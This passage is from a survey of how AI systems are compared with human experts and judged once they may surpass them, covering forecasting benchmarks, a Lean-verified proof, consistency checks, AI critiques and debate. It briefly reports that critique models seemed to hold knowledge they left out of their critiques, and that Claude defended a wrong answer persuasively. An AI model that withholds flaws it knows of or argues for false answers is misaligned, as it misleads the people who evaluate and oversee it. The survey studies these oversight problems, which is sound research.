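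- the time and resources they had, how long they actually took, and what motivated them to do well

The developer must include all of this in the model's own report, even if the original benchmark paper already contains it. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could get full marks for openly describing a bad baseline.

Leaving out the human score can hide an important result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on three models. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how capable it was. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, they found that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and possibly matched them on the other three.

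Reed and colleagues point out that one of those comparisons was uneven. On a test of solving problems in virology experiments, the experts had to find every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick one option, but 35% and 44%, respectively, when they had to find every correct one. Reporting a human score without the format of the human test can therefore mislead readers almost as much as reporting no human score.

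*STREAM (ChemBio)* allows a developer to omit a human baseline that is infeasible or uninformative, if the developer explains why and gives readers another way to interpret the score. A baseline may be infeasible because it costs too much or the test involves prohibited substances. It may also be uninformative because the task is trivial for people or because weaker models have already far surpassed the experts. For full marks, the developer has to support the explanation, for instance with a rough estimate of the cost.

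Developers whose models are not among the most advanced can instead compare them with a stronger model. Developers of leading models can ask experts what scores would worry them. In the standard's invented example, eight biosecurity experts set thresholds over three rounds of a Delphi process, in which people typically revise their estimates after seeing a summary of the group's answers. This costs much less than testing people, but it measures experts' opinions about a test, and they could misjudge how hard the test is. Comparing each model only with other models carries a different risk, which the standard calls ratcheting. Each new model may look only slightly more capable than the last while the absolute level of capability becomes dangerous.

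Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, score the benchmarks themselves on 46 criteria, one of which is the human baseline:

| Points | What the benchmark's makers provide |
|---|---|
| 0 | No human score and no explanation |
| 5 | A passing mention of human performance |
| 10 | A human score, without how they obtained it |
| 15 | A human score and how they obtained it |

A task that people can't do at all is exempt. Points depend on how clearly the baseline is described, not on its quality, so a clearly described test of one PhD student could get all 15. The baseline is also only one of 14 criteria for a benchmark's design, so raising its score from 0 to 15 adds only about one point to the average design score, which is also out of 15. GPQA's weighted average across all areas was 11.0, against 5.5 for the widely used MMLU, but these averages don't show whether either benchmark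 has a trustworthy human score. Readers have to look at the baseline criterion separately for that.

### Putting people and models on one scale

In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to solve a related problem, which is that people and models have rarely taken all the same tests. It started from a method by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model from many overlapping results. The group then added human scores as if each kind of person were another model:

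| Group or model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.54 |
| GPT-5, then the strongest model in the data | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

To get this order, the group dropped 8 of the 38 benchmarks and kept mainly technical and scientific ones. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above the domain expert. Ordinary people had mostly taken common-sense tests, while skilled generalists had mostly taken difficult science tests and scored lower. The common-sense tests are easy for people but used to be hard for AI, and the method treated a high score on them as a sign of high ability.

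Dropping those benchmarks is reasonable for a scale that covers only technical skills, and the group limits its claims to those skills. But it also removes results that conflict with the idea of a single scale, so the sensible order of the human groups is weak evidence that the scale works. One commenter objected to the labels, pointing out that average people and domain experts are still employable. The group replied that matching experts on short, well-defined questions doesn't mean a system can replace them at work.

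The labels also cover very different kinds of data, and most human groups have only two to four scores. The committee of experts has two in the technical list: the 35% of FrontierMath competition problems that at least one of the eight teams solved, and a 79.6% rate of agreement between finance experts. Neither score comes from a committee that had to settle on one answer.

The top-performer level also has only two scores in that list, from the Olympiad medallist and the best player on GeoBench, a test of locating photographs. The group forecast that AI would reach this level by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028, but advised readers to treat the date with caution. A ten-month interval is far too narrow if choosing a different mathematician or GeoBench player could change the level AI has to reach.

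Better human data would help more than a more elaborate statistical model. Researchers could give the same people both the common-sense and the scientific tests to show how much harder one is than the other for people. Most common-sense questions take seconds to answer, so adding them to a session with experts would cost very little. Giving ordinary people the difficult science tests would cost more, and many of their answers would be guesses. But even a score close to chance would help place the average human below the expert without dropping any benchmarks.

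## Judging a system when no expert is better than it

When a doctor and an AI system give different diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. When doctors were clearly better, evaluators could assume that the mistake was the system's. Once the system may be better, the same rate of agreement can fit very different scores. Suppose an expert gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and a system gives the same answer as the expert on 77 of them. The system could have repeated all 20 of the expert's mistakes and added 23 of its own, for a score of 57. It could also have avoided all 20 and made three others, for a score of 97.

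To tell these cases apart, evaluators need evidence that doesn't assume the expert is right. In chess they can get it from games between engines, and in medicine from following up patients. For questions about politics, economics and world events, they can compare forecasts with what happens.

### Forecasts and what happened next

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 90% chance of passing and a strike a 60% chance of going ahead. The bill passes, but the union calls off the strike. The errors are 0.1 and 0.6, so the Brier score is the average of 0.01 and 0.36, which is 0.185. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating confidence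 worsens a forecaster's expected score. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. The institute's earlier report, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave the superforecasters a score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample, 0.101 (lower is better), and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions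 from prediction markets, which often require judgment about one-off events.

A test comparing the accuracy of Cassi's system with that of the superforecasters found no significant difference (p = 0.41). As with Microsoft's claim of parity in translation, noisy data make a real difference harder to detect. The institute therefore calls parity likely and doesn't claim that AI is ahead.

Another problem is that the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, and the AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the comparison, collected their objections in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. One was that so many systems enter the benchmark that some will eventually pass the human score by luck. If 20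 systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* also notes that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on a preliminary ranking in March 2026, but three had fallen below them by April as more questions resolved.

The forecasting site Metaculus allows a more direct comparison because it scores its professional forecasters and AI bots head to head. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the top ten bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports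 in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was in first place in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, in August 2026, and that AI agents held five of the top ten places. The best systems are therefore about level with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, although a small lead for either side would be hard to detect.

Detecting a small gap between two forecasters takes many questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a forecaster with random noise in its probabilities beats a perfect forecaster in 24% of 50-question tournaments. If the difference between two forecasters' scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15, researchers would need about 440 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.02, the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. For a gap of 0.01, they would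 need about 1,760.

Evaluators then have to wait for the answers. A new system appears on ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after entering, and by then its developer may have a better one. For a question about 2040, the wait is too long for the method to be useful for checking today's systems.

Some questions never get an answer that can be used to score a forecast. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) names conditional forecasts as an open challenge, such as forecasts of how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Nobody can score the forecast if the Democrats lose, and even if they win, nobody sees what the market would have done otherwise. A forecast can also change the outcome, as when a flood warning leads a town to build a wall that prevents the damage.

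### A proof too long for anyone to referee

A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a suitable language, so mathematicians don't have to wait for events. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge published a four-page note but no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A referee who read one line per second without sleeping would need more than six months to read it.

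The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. It used four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the release, each of which guards against a way that a computer check can mislead:

| What could go wrong | How the communities ruled it out |
|---|---|
| The code states a different problem | The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and experts had vetted it |
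| Part of the code doesn't run | Dozens of people compiled all of it and got the same proof file |
| A changed definition or an extra axiom makes a false proof look valid | Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with a clean copy of the statement |
| The checking program has a bug | Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one |

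Checkers can have bugs. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Lean's official checker once had one, which its developers fixed within four hours. It also says that two of the independent checkers took 3 minutes 15 seconds and just under 28 minutes to check the Riemann proof.

People still had to judge whether the statement was the right one, but this was a much smaller job than checking the proof. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two of the code's 175,187 files contain the whole claim. One states what Alpöge proved, and the other proves it by citing results from the remaining files.

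The check established that the hypothesis is true but didn't show why. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they looked forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas, and Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported on 25 November that there was still no complete explanation for human readers. Automatic summaries are a poor substitute so far. The map's makers used a program to guess which area of mathematics each file belonged to, and its guesses matched a language model's classification only about half the time. Mathematicians can already use the hypothesis as a step in other proofs, but they have to understand Alpöge's methods before applying them to a different problem.

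Mechanical checking works only when people can state exactly what they want. Nobody can write in Lean what makes a legal memo useful to a client. Even in software, where formal proofs are possible, the specification can be wrong. If it doesn't forbid deleting customers' files, a program that provably meets it may still delete them.

### Catching a system in a contradiction

Evaluators can sometimes prove that a system is wrong without knowing the right answer. If a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting past the group stage. A lower figure would mean that at least one of the two forecasts was wrong, regardless of how Argentina played.

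Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general test. If f(x) is the system's answer to question x, a consistency rule has the form

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here P is a relation between the questions, which a person can verify, and Q is a relation that the true answers must satisfy if P holds. In the football example, P is the fact that a team can't win the tournament without surviving the group stage, and Q is the rule that the team's probability of winning can't exceed its probability of surviving the group stage.

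The team first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any person. Leela rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating shouldn't change. In 200,000 such positions, it changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Leela's rating should also stay roughly the same after it plays the move it recommends. In one position from a master-level game, the recommended move cut its estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to zero.

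A beginner can see that something is wrong in these cases, much as a beginner can see that KataGo's ring of stones is in danger. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of three to seven. But when the team looked for bad positions deliberately instead of at random, it found up to nine times as many, so a low failure rate on random positions doesn't mean that contradictions are hard to find.

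Fluri and colleagues tested the forecasts of two older OpenAI models against four rules. The table shows the share of tests with a strong violation, meaning one that scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the first rule, a violation was strong if the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
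| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for successive years move in the only possible direction (a 100-metre record can't get slower) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on the simple rules but only slightly better on Bayes' rule. Prompting it to consider each question together with its opposite reduced violations of the first rule to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording rule rose to 17.3%.

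In the legal tests, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant suspects bail. The team then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse and asked again. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. A lawyer can see that these pairs of decisions are inconsistent without knowing the right decision in any of the cases.

A contradiction between two of a system's answers doesn't show which one is wrong, and a lack of contradictions is little evidence that the answers are right. A forecaster who took every probability of rain from the last century's records could satisfy all the rules of probability without predicting a single storm. Fluri and colleagues make the same point about their own method, and warn against trusting a future system just because it passes simple checks.

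Consistency can still be a useful sign of accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures contradictions by how much money someone could make from them. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election and is willing to bet at those odds, an opponent can sell the forecaster a ticket on each party for 60 cents. Only one ticket can pay out a dollar, so the opponent makes at least 20 cents whoever wins. The actual measure uses a more complex market, in which contradictions matter more near 0% and 100%. It rates giving an event 89% and its opposite 1% as more than five times as bad as giving them 50% and 60%, although both pairs miss 100% by ten points.

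The more consistent forecasters also had better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules about conditional probability but weak for other rules. Consistency checks could therefore give early evidence of how accurate forecasts for distant years are, and the team published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. But when the team adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the opportunities for profit, the forecasts became more consistent only on the rules used for the adjustment, and they didn't become more accurate. This is probably because knowledge of the world makes forecasters both accurate and consistent, and adjusting their forecasts afterwards doesn't add to that knowledge.

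Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by using the reasoning behind the forecasts. Their GPT-5.1 forecaster could search the news but still contradicted itself across related questions. They trained a smaller model to read its reasoning on a group of such questions and revise the probabilities together. This removed 82–90% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without access to the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%. Asking a model without this training to reconcile the forecasts removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse.

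Newer models may make fewer easy-to-find contradictions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did very well on two consistency measures. It compared the probabilities a model gave to different outcomes of one event. Yuan and colleagues looked across separate questions, which may explain why they found more violations.

The same logic applies to disagreements between judges. Suppose two AI judges each mark 100 answers as right or wrong and disagree on 30 of them. One judge must be wrong in each of those 30 cases, so they can't both be 90% accurate, because that would allow at most 20 mistakes between them. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) turns this kind of check into alarms that need no answer key. It also describes their main limit, which is that they can't show that judges who agree are correct. As AI judges become more alike, the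 alarms will go off less often, even if the judges aren't becoming more accurate.

### Checking one criticism at a time

People can often check a specific criticism of work they could not have produced. Only a specialist was likely to notice the theorem that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro misstated in First Proof's June round. But if another AI system points to the line and explains the problem, a mathematician from a neighbouring field can look up the theorem and confirm the error in minutes.

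In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI researchers tested AI-written critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. But the models seemed to have relevant knowledge that didn't appear in their critiques, so a critique that finds no flaws is weak evidence that the work is sound.

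The more errors a critic misses, the weaker its approval is as evidence that a proof is correct. Suppose half of all proofs contain an error, and the critic catches 80% of the faulty ones and never raises a false alarm. Of 100 proofs, it will pass 60, and ten of those will be wrong. Evaluators can estimate the miss rate by planting errors, but a very capable system's real errors may be harder to find than any a person would think to plant.

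Criticisms also have to be easy to check, and many aren't. In Kim and colleagues' study, even specialists who could read the paper agreed only modestly better than chance about which criticisms were correct. A criticism such as "the sample is too small for this conclusion" is harder to check than "this equation has the wrong sign" because it requires a judgment about the whole study.

In a debate, a second AI system can rebut the first. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. But in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues found that people did about equally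 well with or without arguments and rebuttals for competing answers.

The positive result may not carry over to a system that is better than its judge. Khan's debaters had an advantage because they had read the story, and they could quote passages that the judges could trust. A dispute over a company's strategy has no such text to quote. An AI system may also be good at defending a wrong answer, as Claude was in Liu and colleagues' quiz, although nobody argued against it there.

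### Scoring people and AI together

Some researchers would rather measure what people can achieve with an AI system than whether it beats them. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of autonomous, superhuman performance steer developers towards replacing people. It proposes evaluating teams of people and AI instead, in the hope that developers will then build systems that complement human abilities.

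Researchers can measure a system's contribution by comparing people who have it with people who have no AI, but the second group is getting hard to recruit. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in METR's studies of programmers. The first study, with data from early 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. In a follow-up, many more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who did take part probably benefited least from it, which would make AI look less useful than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part.

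In a pilot published in November 2026, METR avoided the problem by giving every participant AI. It randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

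This figure compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with working alone. It also applies to only one task. If that task takes up 40% of a researcher's week and nothing else gets faster, the week's work takes 0.6 + 0.4/1.8, or 82%, of the time it took before, a speed-up of about 1.2 times.

The LessWrong forum post *cyborg uplift studies* suggests a way to keep the comparison with unaided people. Evaluators would estimate once how long each task takes a person without AI, for example 80 hours to build a simple JavaScript interpreter, and then time people doing the tasks with each new model. The post estimates that 50 tasks, each taking about an hour with AI, would cost roughly $10,000 per model. But because the unaided times would be estimated only once, an error in them would affect every later result, as it can on METR's time-horizon scale.

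Testing a team still requires a way to judge the work. METR's pilot had one, because anybody can measure how fast a program runs. But if nobody can tell whether an AI system's business plan is better than an executive's, they also can't judge whether a plan the two wrote together is better.

A team's score also doesn't show how well the AI system does alone. If two teams each solve 80% of a set of problems, one team's system might solve 78% by itself and the other's only 30%. People can even lower the score. When Cohen and colleagues' students saw ChatGPT-5's answers without explanations, they scored worse than if they had copied every answer. An employer deciding whether to give staff an AI assistant needs the team's score, but a regulator who wants to know whether a system could break into a company's network unaided has to test it alone.
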